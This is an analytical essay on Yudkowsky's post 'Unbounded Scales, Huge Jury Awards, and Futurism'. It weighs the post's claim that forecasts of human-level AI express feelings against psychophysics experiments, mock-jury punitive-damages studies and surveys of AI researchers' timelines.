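# Yudkowsky's "Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism": do dates for human-level AI mean anything?

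## What the post argues

Researchers, investors and writers often say how many years away they think human-level AI is, meaning roughly AI that can do what people can do, and their answers differ widely. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the answers differ because each one mostly expresses how the speaker feels about AI, on a scale the speaker made up. He took the idea from experiments on punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm.

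The explanation appeared in *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*, a post of under a thousand words on the blog Overcoming Bias, dated 29 November 2007. The post later became a chapter of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, Yudkowsky's book of collected essays, which is available in full on the website Read the Sequences. The chapter before it covers evaluability, the difficulty people have in judging how good something is when they see it alone. The chapter after it covers the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spreads to the others. The post overlaps with both, since it describes people making a judgment with nothing to compare against and using a feeling in place of an estimate.

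### Rating loudness with and without a reference

The argument starts with psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive. An instrument can measure the energy in a sound, but an experimenter has to ask the listener how loud it seems. The listener can answer on a bounded scale, with fixed ends such as "very quiet" and "very loud", or on an unbounded scale, which has a meaningful zero ("not audible at all") and no upper limit. For an unbounded scale, the experimenter normally supplies a modulus, a reference sound with an assigned number. If the reference sound is 10, a listener writes 20 for a sound that seems twice as loud.

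Listeners do this consistently enough to yield a law. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *Calculating the Perceived Level of Light and Sound*, recalled that in 1953 he had measured loudness and brightness by three different procedures and found that both grew as the cube root of the intensity of the stimulus. Written out, with L for loudness, E for sound energy and k for a constant:

L = k × E^(1/3)

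To double L, E has to rise by a factor of 2³, or 8, which is why Yudkowsky says a noise needs about eight times the energy to sound twice as loud. *Perceived Level of Noise by Mark VII and Decibels (E)* (Stevens, 1972) gives the same relation in decibels, with perceived loudness doubling every 9 dB, or about 7.9 times the energy. The factor of eight is approximate. Stevens (1955) settled on an exponent of 0.3 for a 1,000-cycle tone, which means a doubling takes 10 dB, or ten times the energy.

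*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), one of the two papers Yudkowsky cites, is less precise than he is on this point. It applies the exponent of one third to the amplitude of the sound. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the exponent for amplitude should be about two thirds. Taken literally, the paper's version would require 64 times the energy to double the perceived loudness. This doesn't affect the argument about AI, which depends only on people being able to report ratios between sensations in an orderly way.

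Suppose now that the experimenter offers an unbounded scale and no modulus. Each listener then makes one up. In the post's example, one person gives sound X a 10 and sound Y a 15. If a second person gives X a 100, a good guess for that person's rating of Y is 150. The numbers differ tenfold and the ratio is the same. It helps to write each rating as a product:

rating = m × s

Here s is how strong the sound seems and m is the listener's private multiplier. Dividing one rating by another from the same listener cancels m, so people's ratios agree even when their numbers differ. A third listener who has rated nothing yet could call X a 1 or a 1,000, and nobody can predict which. Nobody can work out the two factors, s and m, from a single rating either.

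Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, give an example with a wider gap, in which one observer rates two stimuli at 200 and 500 and another rates the same two at 10 and 25. They conclude that scaling without a modulus makes judgments of any one stimulus vary extremely widely. Kahneman and colleagues add that, in the laboratory, some observers give high numbers to everything and others give low ones. The answers to any single stimulus also have a long tail on the high side, so a few very large numbers should be expected on this kind of scale.

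Yudkowsky writes that when people rate a single sound in this way, nearly all the variance comes from the choice of modulus rather than the sound. For one sound this is close to true by definition, because everyone hears the same sound. The claim is more informative for several sounds, where it means that differences between listeners can far outweigh differences between the sounds.

Psychophysicists usually treat these private multipliers as noise, according to Kahneman and colleagues, since apart from cases such as deafness there is little reason to think that a person who gives low numbers hears less. But there is evidence that the multipliers are not entirely arbitrary. In *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, Zwislocki and Goodman (1980) ran six series of experiments with 78 people, most of them rating short bursts of tone, and gave them no reference number, or modulus. Different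 groups still gave about the same average number for the same loudness. Zwislocki and Goodman also cite an earlier experiment by Ward, in which listeners were told at the start that a certain tone counted as 10 and then heard it many times without the label. By the end, their average rating for it had drifted to 2.08, close to what people give the tone without a modulus. Zwislocki and Goodman suggest that numbers acquire an absolute size for people through counting. Their results mean that some numbers are more likely than others even without a modulus, though they concern group averages, and individuals can still scatter widely around an average that repeats.

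### From sounds to juries to years

Yudkowsky's argument runs through loudness and jury awards before it reaches AI. In steps:

1. People can rate sensations on an unbounded scale if they have a modulus.
2. Without one they invent their own, so their ratios agree and their numbers do not.
3. A single number from a single person therefore reveals little about the thing rated unless one knows that person's modulus.
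4. Punitive damages put jurors in this position. Dollars start at zero and have no ceiling, and the court supplies no reference case with a price attached.
5. Experiments with mock jurors found the expected pattern, in which people agreed about how severely to punish and about which cases were worse, but not about dollars.
6. A punitive award is therefore better understood as an attitude expression, an answer that reports how strongly someone feels, than as an economic valuation.
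7. "How long will it be until we have human-level AI?" also invites a number with a zero and no upper limit, and the answers Yudkowsky had heard were "all over the map".
8. Many predictions about the future, AI dates among them, are likewise best considered as attitude expressions.

Laboratory research supports steps 1 to 6. For the move to AI, Yudkowsky offers one anecdote, in which a mainstream AI researcher told him that human-level AI was "Five hundred years" away. Yudkowsky asks what the 500 could have meant. The researcher had not observed the future. He also could not have used what Yudkowsky calls the "standard bogus method", which relies on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That method usually projects the growth of computing power forward until it matches some estimate of the brain's, which gives a date much less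 than 500 years away.

With those sources ruled out, Yudkowsky proposes that the man was answering an easier question, which is how difficult the AI problem feels on a scale where zero is "not difficult at all". On a bounded scale, he argues, every sane person would mark the far right-hand end, because everything feels extremely hard to someone who does not know how to do it. An unbounded scale has no such end, so people make up a number that stands for "extremely difficult", perhaps 50, 100 or 500, and then add the word "years". On this account, two researchers who gave dates 450 years apart might agree completely about how hard the problem is.

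He thinks other people are instead reporting how positive they feel about AI, with lower numbers for warmer feelings. If so, enthusiasts should give earlier dates than people who dislike the idea. A survey could test this, but the post doesn't include one. By contrast, if everyone is expressing the feeling that AI is extremely hard, the dates differ because each person uses a different private multiplier, and the differences should follow no pattern.

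The argument combines two ideas. The first is substitution, in which a person asked about time answers a question about feeling instead. The second is that the scale has no modulus, so the number chosen to express the feeling is arbitrary. The second idea is enough in the jury case, because expressing a feeling is at least part of a juror's job. Sunstein and colleagues note that one accepted purpose of punitive damages is to express social outrage at serious wrongdoing, so a juror who turns outrage into dollars has understood the question. Forecasts of AI also involve substitution, because a researcher who turns a sense of difficulty into years has answered a different question from the one Yudkowsky asked.

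This makes the argument about AI dates weaker than it looks. Only someone converting a feeling into units needs a modulus. Kahneman and colleagues point out that whether a bald eagle is big depends on what one compares it with, but its size in metres does not. A year is also a fixed unit, so someone who is really trying to estimate a length of time needs no reference technology with a number attached. Their estimate can be badly wrong without expressing an attitude. The missing modulus therefore cannot by itself show that AI dates express feelings. The post first has to establish that people answer a question about their feelings in place of the question about time, and for that it offers the "five hundred years" story and a process of elimination.

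In the loudness and jury studies, each person rated several sounds or lawsuits, and the ratios or rankings agreed from person to person. That is how psychologists know that private multipliers explain the scatter in those ratings and awards. Yudkowsky had only one answer per person, about one technology. Those answers could scatter because of private multipliers, because the speakers hold different beliefs about what AI requires, or because they understand "human-level" differently, a term the post does not define. We can't tell which from the scatter alone. Asking the same people about other technologies would have helped.

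### How much the post claims

The post's main claim is weaker than it may first appear. Yudkowsky writes that "many futuristic predictions" are best considered as attitude expressions, which allows for exceptions and for predictions that express more than an attitude. He introduces his account of what the number 500 meant with "As far as I can guess", and a guess is about as much as his evidence supports.

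The closing sentence is stronger. If the time estimates represent anything other than attitude expressions on an unbounded scale, Yudkowsky writes, "I have been unable to determine it." He is reporting a failed search among the answers he had come across by 2007, and a single example of a date with some other basis would overturn his conclusion. His own text arguably contains one. A date extrapolated from Moore's Law may be bogus, as he says, but whoever produced it did a calculation, and the result depends on figures for chips and brains as well as on mood.

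The post does not claim that AI dates from anyone carry no information about when AI will arrive, nor does this follow from the psychophysics. A loudness rating without a modulus still carries information about loudness, because it can be compared with the same listener's rating of a second sound. Similarly, if how hard AI feels to researchers changes as the field advances, their dates could move in the right direction over time even if the absolute numbers meant little. Yudkowsky did hold that the time to AI is "just not very predictable", but he leaves out his reasons, saying they are a long discussion of their own. Someone who accepted those reasons would distrust AI dates whether or not the dates express feelings.

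### Anchoring is a different problem

Readers who know some psychology may confuse this with anchoring, the pull of an answer towards a number the person has just been led to consider, which also makes numerical answers unreliable. Anchoring is one of the best-documented effects in research on judgment. Kahneman and colleagues discuss it separately from scaling and name two conditions that appear to be sufficient for it: some uncertainty about the right answer, and a procedure that makes the person consider a particular number as a possible answer. In a study they describe, visitors to a San Francisco museum said whether the height of California's tallest redwood was more or less than a given figure, then estimated the height. The mean estimate was 282 feet when the figure was 180 feet, and 844 feet when it was 1,200 feet.

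Every visitor in that study knew what a foot was, and the question was one of fact, so they had no feeling to convert and needed no modulus. Their answers were distorted by a number that the experimenters had put into the question. An anchor that everyone hears biases answers by pulling them towards the same place, whereas answers scatter when nobody supplies a modulus and each person sets their own scale. *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) likewise treats the variability of judgments without a modulus as noise and the influence of anchors as a source of bias.

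The question "Will human-level AI arrive before or after 2040?" contains an anchor, because 2040 is a possible answer. A modulus sets the scale with a number for something else, as in "If a working fusion power plant counts as 30 years away, how far away is human-level AI?" A modulus may also act as an anchor, since people who have just heard "30" may stay near it. Kahneman and colleagues also find that anchors easily move dollar answers, which they take as a sign that the private multipliers behind those answers are arbitrary too.

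Yudkowsky argues throughout from the missing modulus and does not discuss anchors. In his anecdote, nobody mentions a year before the researcher says "Five hundred years". Evidence that a suggested date can shift people's forecasts would therefore not show that the forecasts express how hard AI feels or how much anyone likes it.

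## What the jury experiments found

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports the experiment that Yudkowsky relies on. The researchers recruited jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, paid them $35 each and gave them short descriptions of lawsuits in which an injured customer had sued a company. Each of the ten basic stories had one version with a medium-sized company and one with a large company. Four of the stories also came with either a milder or a more serious injury, which made 28 cases in total. Each person read one version of each story and had to assume that the court had already awarded $200,000 in compensation and that only punitive damages were undecided.

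One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another group rated how severe the punishment should be, also from 0 to 6, and a third group named an amount in dollars.

In the Read the Sequences version of his post, Yudkowsky says there were 867 participants. The researchers report 899 in two papers, from 1997 and 1999. The larger number fits the rest of the data, because the 1999 paper reports an average of 107 answers for each combination of case and question, which is what 899 people judging ten cases each would produce. With 867 people, the average would be 103. Yudkowsky may have taken his number from an analysis that left some people out, but that is a guess, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

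### Agreement about punishment, scatter in dollars

The researchers attributed the spread in the answers to differences between the cases, to some people giving high or low answers to everything, and to noise, which includes one person's unusual reaction to one case. The part that comes from the cases is the variance explained. Kahneman and colleagues' 1999 paper reports it both for the raw answers and for ranks, which order each person's answers from lowest to highest.

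| Question | Variance explained, raw answers | Variance explained, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0 to 6) | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment (0 to 6) | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages (dollars) | 6% | 51% |

Yudkowsky quotes the 49%, 51% and 6% figures. He concludes that someone who knew the case could guess the punishment rating well, but that the dollar award would be "completely unpredictable".

The gap between 49% and 6% is large, but people were also far from full agreement on the ratings. More than two thirds of the spread in the outrage ratings came from something other than differences between the cases. Near-perfect agreement appears only in the averages of large groups. Sunstein and colleagues compared the average punishment ratings of men and women, of different ethnic groups, and of people of different ages and incomes, and found a median correlation of .99 between groups. Averaging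 over that many people removes most individual differences, and combining many people's dollar awards has much the same effect. When the researchers ranked the 28 cases by median award, the order closely matched the order by average punishment rating, with a correlation of .92.

Sunstein and colleagues also simulated twelve-person juries by drawing twelve people's answers at random for each case and treating the median as the verdict. They repeated this until they had 60 sets of verdicts on all 28 cases, then checked how well one set predicted another. The typical correlation was .89 for punishment ratings and .87 for outrage ratings, but .42 for dollar awards. In one case involving a large company and a serious injury, the median simulated award was $2 million, and 95% of the awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

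With 30-member juries, the correlation for dollars rose to .80. So individual dollar answers contained information about the cases, but twelve were too few to reveal it reliably. Ratings were more efficient. Sunstein and colleagues converted the punishment ratings of twelve people into dollars, using a formula fitted to the whole sample, and compared the result with the median award of everyone who judged the case. For the typical case, the verdicts of juries that answered in dollars missed that median by more than twice as much as the converted ratings did.

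### What logarithms recover

Yudkowsky leaves out one result from the 1999 paper. When Kahneman and colleagues took the logarithm of each award, the share of the variance explained by the cases rose from 6% to 42%. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $10,000 to $100,000 counts the same as the step from $1 million to $10 million, so a few enormous awards no longer dominate the variance. The cases then explained nearly as much of the variance in the dollar awards as in the raw punishment ratings, and more than in the raw outrage ratings.

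An invented example helps to show what logarithms can and can't repair. Suppose three jurors agree exactly that three cases deserve punishment in the ratio 1:2:4, but each has a different private multiplier. Their awards, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror with multiplier 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Juror with multiplier 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Juror with multiplier 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

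The cases explain only 13% of the variance in these nine numbers, although the jurors agree about the cases. Differences between the jurors' averages account for 68%. The remaining 19% would count as noise, even though nobody made an error. It arises because the third juror's multiplier of 100 also widens the gaps between cases, so that juror's awards differ by hundreds, while the first juror's differ by one or two.

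If we replace each juror's awards with ranks, all three jurors give the order 1, 2, 3, and the cases explain 100% of the variation. If we only take logarithms, the cases explain 8%, which is less than with the raw awards. Logarithms turn each juror's multiplier into a fixed distance between that juror and the others, and in this example those distances are larger than the distances between the cases. If we also subtract each juror's average log award, the cases explain 100% again.

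In the real data, taking logarithms alone raised the cases' share of the variance to 42%. Everything else, including the jurors' multipliers, produced at most 58%, or about 1.4 times as much as the cases. In the example, by contrast, the multipliers produce eleven times as much variance as the cases on a log scale. Arbitrary moduli therefore can't account for nearly all of the spread in the real log awards, even if the differences between jurors' general levels were entirely arbitrary.

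The rankings suggest that multipliers account for much less than 58%. A multiplier cannot change how a juror ranks the cases, yet the cases explained only 51% of the variance in the ranked awards. The other 49% must come from jurors who ranked the cases differently or answered inconsistently. If disagreement and inconsistency were as large relative to the effect of the cases on the log scale as they are in the rankings, they would account for about 40 of the 58 percentage points, leaving about 18 for multipliers. This estimate is rough because ranking also changes the size of the gaps between answers, but it implies a smaller role for private multipliers than Yudkowsky gives them.

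I would not carry the 42% over to other questions.

The share of variance that the cases explain depends on how much the cases differ, so a set of similar cases would have given a lower figure. These cases ranged from minor ones, in which the typical simulated jury awarded nothing, to ones worth $1 million or more. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have adjusted or dropped the answers of zero, and the result may depend on how they did it. Taking logarithms helped much less in a study of what people said they would pay towards 37 public causes, most of them environmental, raising the share of variance explained from 4% to 8%.

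Ranking a person's answers or subtracting their average requires several answers from the same person, so neither method can be used on a real juror's award or a single AI date. Taking the logarithm of a single answer is possible, but it doesn't remove that person's multiplier.

### Whether the multipliers are arbitrary

A juror who gives high awards in every case may have picked a large number for no reason, but may also be harsher than other jurors or believe that it takes more money to hurt a company. Kahneman and colleagues list three ways to tell whether such differences are arbitrary.

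One test is whether the numbers predict behaviour. Studies of willingness to pay found that people say they would pay substantially more than they do. The stated sums could still predict payment, because if everyone overstated by the same factor, people who named higher sums would still pay more. Mock jurors can't be tested this way, since they never hand down a real award.

Another test is to look for characteristics that go with high or low answers. For willingness to pay, correlations with income and with involvement in environmental issues were usually low or absent. For the mock jurors, the researchers found no significant correlation between the average size of a person's awards and their demographic attributes, or the importance they gave to features of the cases such as malice and harm. This is the best evidence that the multipliers are arbitrary, though Sunstein and colleagues report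 one exception, that women gave higher awards than men on a log scale. Women in the rating groups also gave higher ratings, by about half a point for outrage and a third of a point for punishment, so their higher awards probably reflect a harsher view of the companies.

An irrelevant number can also move the answers. People offered an average of $20 a year to save 50,000 seabirds after considering a figure of $5, and $143 after considering $400. But this is anchoring, which also moved the redwood estimates, and those involved no private multiplier. It shows that people were unsure of their answers, though they may still have had some reason for them.

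Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have the data to say how much of the variation was arbitrary and how much was meaningful. The design of the jury study made this hard to find out because separate groups gave the ratings and the awards, so nobody could check whether the people who gave the highest awards also wanted the most severe punishment.

The experiment does not rule out the possibility that jurors agree about how bad the conduct was but differ about how much money would deter a company. The search for correlated characteristics is only indirect evidence against this, because the researchers looked at how much weight people gave to malice and harm, and those weights are weak evidence of what people think a $1 million penalty does to a large firm. Sunstein and colleagues argue that jurors think mainly about retribution, not deterrence. But a juror who wants a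 company to suffer still needs some idea of how much money that takes, and the researchers describe a lack of consensus on this point. Two jurors who disagree about it hold different beliefs about companies, and one of them may be closer to the truth.

Jurors awarded more against larger companies. The average award was $1,009,994 against large companies and $526,398 against medium-sized ones, although size had no significant effect on the outrage or punishment ratings. So when jurors translated punishment into dollars, they relied at least partly on a shared reason.

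Supplying a modulus is a more direct test of whether its absence causes the scatter. Sunstein and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues in which information about awards in similar cases sharply reduced the variability of pain and suffering awards. Some participants saw four example cases with their awards, which comes close to a modulus. Others saw the average award for the same type of injury. The average could have acted as an anchor, so that group's result doesn't show that the missing modulus had caused the scatter.

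Comparing cases can also change how much outrage people feel. In another experiment, 114 people set punitive damages for a child's injury, for a business fraud, or for both. When people saw only one case, the median award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, 75% gave more for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. The order would not have reversed if each person had multiplied a fixed level of outrage by their own multiplier. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the fraud aroused much less outrage once people could compare it with a badly hurt child.

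### Discussion and real verdicts

The members of the simulated juries never talked to each other. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had 3,048 people from Phoenix, Arizona, give their own judgments and then deliberate in 509 mock juries. Deliberation made the dollar awards more erratic. Members of each jury could hear each other's numbers and had to agree on one, but different juries had no common scale. Juries gave less than their members had individually favoured in the mildest cases and more in the serious ones, and in 21% of cases the verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned.

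By 2002 researchers had run about twenty of these experiments with mock jurors and juries, according to Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collected them. The main criticism of the method is that reading a short summary is very different from sitting through a trial. Sunstein and colleagues concede much of this about their first study, in which participants heard no lawyers, saw no demand from the plaintiff and did not set the compensation themselves. They reply that lawyers' arguments could either widen or narrow the differences. Participants in the Phoenix study did deliberate, but that doesn't show what would happen in a full trial.

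Real verdicts can look erratic. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW, argued in the same court before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. These verdicts are a poor illustration of a missing modulus, because zero means the same thing on any scale. The two juries apparently disagreed about whether to punish BMW at all.

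In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (1997) found that objective characteristics of real cases, especially the compensation awarded, predicted the logarithm of the punitive award fairly well. They concluded that critics had overstated how unpredictable juries are. Sunstein and colleagues agreed about the logarithms but replied that plaintiffs and defendants live in a world of dollars, "not of log dollars". An error that is modest on a log scale can still ruin a company. Schkade and colleagues added that their own experiments held the compensation constant, so differences in compensation could not explain the scatter they had found. In real trials, the compensation may act as an anchor, which would make awards more predictable without giving jurors a better sense of what a dollar of punishment means.

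Exxon paid for both the Texas and the Phoenix studies while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. Still, Exxon had an obvious interest in evidence that juries are erratic, which is a reason to look closely at how the researchers framed their results. A defendant contesting an award would naturally stress the 6% figure for raw dollars. The 42% figure for log dollars is more relevant to whether people's numbers contain information about what they are judging.

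## The case that AI dates express feelings

Someone with a belief about when human-level AI will arrive should be able to report it in more than one form. Let F(t) be the probability that person gives to AI arriving within t years. A survey can give a probability and ask for the number of years, or give the number of years and ask for the probability. Both questions sample the same curve, so if F(20) = 50%, the person should answer "20 years" to the first and "50%" to the second.

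A person with no such curve, who has only a sense that AI is very hard or very exciting, must turn that sense into a number on the spot. The number may then depend on how the question is worded. If AI dates express feelings, we should expect large wording effects, meaning that answers change when the question stays the same or nearly so. Surveys of AI researchers have found such effects.

### One survey, four ways of asking

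In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those they reached.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants to forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others to forecast "full automation of labor", which is achieved when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Within each group, half the participants gave the number of years until the chance of reaching the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching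 it within three fixed periods, the longest of which was 40 years for high-level machine intelligence and 50 for full automation of labor. The researchers assigned the question wordings at random, so differences in who answered cannot explain large gaps between the forecasts.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047, and the same chance of their doing all occupations by 2116. The tasks forecast also depended on the question's format, with the 50% point 17 years away when people named years and 34 when they named probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, calls the two formats logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the probability curve. It found a format effect in every forecasting question and in the pilot studies.

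Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from the 2023 survey. The ranges below leave out the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance: median | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 50% chance: range | 7 to 50 | 20 to 200 |
| Chance within 20 years: median | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 20 years: range | 4% to 75% | 0% to 30% |

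Like the dollar awards in the jury studies, the answers in years have a long tail on the high side. A few people wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. For a 90% chance of automating all occupations, the 85th percentile answer was 500 years, the same figure that Yudkowsky's researcher gave.

The bottom row of the table fits Yudkowsky's account less well. Probabilities run from 0% to 100%, so researchers answering in percentages didn't have to invent a scale, yet their answers for tasks still ranged from 4% to 75%. The lack of an upper limit on dates therefore can't be the only reason researchers disagree about AI. They must also differ in their beliefs or their feelings.

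### How much the wording changed the question

The gap between tasks and occupations is the more striking of the two effects. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for occupations were more than sixty years later than those for tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a wording effect, but participants may have seen the definitions as less closely connected. Connacher Murphy works at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and collect forecasts. In a comment on Bouchard (2025), *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Murphy similarly writes that people can reasonably dispute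 whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

The questions also differed in what came before them. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, people gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. On Yudkowsky's account, thinking about surgeons makes AI feel harder, and people express that stronger feeling as a larger number. But someone honestly trying to estimate a date could also give a later one after being reminded of surgery, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

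The effect of format is cleaner evidence, since the milestone was identical. Its own weakness is that one version named particular periods. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may spread their probabilities across those periods because they are listed. That would be anchoring, which also distorts answers that express no feeling.

Only 7.6% of these researchers said they had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Most were probably working out a date during the survey, which took about 16 minutes, and a feeling would most easily replace an estimate in those conditions. Still, rewording a question did not always change their answers. Three differently worded questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable loss of human power, produced medians of 5%, 10% and 5%.

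### What the averaging adds

The headline dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead. If three people put the chance of AI by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%.

Using medians moved the low end of the curve later and the high end earlier, which narrowed the forecast. With medians, and with the answers about tasks and occupations pooled, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published method put the 80% point at 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of switching to medians as high, but has very low confidence that the switch is an improvement.

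The gap between tasks and occupations already appears in the raw answers, so averaging did not create it. When the two questions are kept separate, each has much the same 50% date under either method. But averaging hides how divided respondents were. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 reflects the average of these groups, but rather few people in them held that view.

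In a footnote, Adamczewski says the spread may not really be disagreement, since the answers depend so much on the wording. He suggests that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". A defender of Yudkowsky would say something similar, although an unstable opinion need not be a feeling.

### Extinction in percentages and in odds

The largest shift of this kind comes from a study of probabilities, not dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of about ten other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times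 lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The format and the examples changed at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The examples may also have worked as anchors. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest-probability examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

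Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are doing what Yudkowsky described: they have an attitude, "extremely unlikely", and take the number from whatever scale is in front of them. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. For Khan, 15% apparently meant "not very worried", much as 500 years may have meant "extremely difficult".

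AI researchers may be less easily moved than the public. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a staff member, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts in the institute's study already had views on the subject. The staff member also expected superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to be more comfortable with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter.

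The reply is plausible, but it was a guess. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the institute's expert panel included tests of wording and that results would follow. None seem to have appeared since. The reply also fits the institute's experts better than it fits the researchers in the 2023 survey, most of whom had not thought much about the timing of AI.

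### Experts and amateurs in older predictions

Before the large surveys, the usual evidence against AI dates was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. If knowing about AI makes no difference to the date a person gives, the date may come from something other than knowledge.

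Katja Grace later found that the comparison between experts and others was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the paper is no longer evidence that experts and amateurs give the same dates. The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that comparison. It could reflect a feeling that AI is near but not imminent, though people who expect AI within their lifetimes may be more likely to publish a date.

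### Do the proposed feelings predict dates?

Wording effects show at most that something other than a settled belief shapes people's answers. Yudkowsky named two feelings that might do so, how difficult AI feels and how much a person likes the idea of it. Both could be tested, but no published study appears to have compared either feeling with the dates that the same people give.

A correlation between how hard people think AI is and how late their dates are would not settle much, because honest forecasters should expect harder problems to take longer. But if the dates differ mainly because of private multipliers, people who give late dates for AI should also give late dates for unrelated technologies, such as fusion power or a city on Mars. The 2023 survey provides only part of this test. Each participant also gave forecasts for four narrower tasks, but all four involve AI, so a person who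 gives late dates for all of them may simply believe that AI is progressing slowly.

Liking is easier to test, because how much someone likes a technology is no reason for it to arrive sooner. The data may already exist in the 2023 survey, whose anonymised answers are public. Nearly all the participants said how good or bad they expected advanced AI to be for humanity. Of the 675 who said what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. Grace and colleagues compare dates by region, time in the field and number of citations, but not by these attitudes. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round of its expert panel that covered both when human-level AI will arrive and how it will affect society, which would allow the same comparison.

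So far the evidence is indirect and mixed. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. They also gave a median chance of 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those from North America. This fits the idea that enthusiasts give earlier dates. But the Asian group's median answer to the questions about extinction was also higher, at 10% compared with 5% for the North American and European groups, so it is hard to call the Asian group simply more positive.

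Evidence from people who fear AI points the other way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a project with 22 participants, in which one group put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25% and the other put it at 0.1%. Asked for the chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the worried group said 88% and the sceptics said 90%. If disliking the prospect of AI pushed people's dates back, the worried group should have given a clearly lower figure. The test is weak because the groups were small and 2100 is so distant that the groups could agree about that year and still differ by decades on the most likely date. Fearing a technology's consequences is also not quite the same as disliking it.

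### What a movable answer can still contain

Wording can change an answer that doesn't express a feeling. An arbitrary number could shift museum visitors' estimates of a redwood's height because they were unsure of the height. AI researchers are surely unsure about AI, so wording could affect their answers in the same way whether they were expressing a vague belief or a feeling.

A wording effect also doesn't by itself make the answers uninformative. Suppose the predicted time to every milestone doubled when the question named probabilities instead of years. A milestone 10 years away would move to 20 and one 30 years away would move to 60, but their order and the ratio between them would stay the same, just as a juror's multiplier doesn't change how that juror ranks cases.

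Question format distorts the dates unevenly. On the tasks question, switching formats doubled the median dates, from 5 years to 10 for a 10% chance and from 20 years to 40 for a 50% chance. On the occupations question, the date for a 10% chance moved only from 40 years to 50. Comparisons between milestones are therefore safest when people answered in the same format. Even then, the difference between a single forecast of 20 years and one of 25 means little, because a change of format can turn 20 years into 40.

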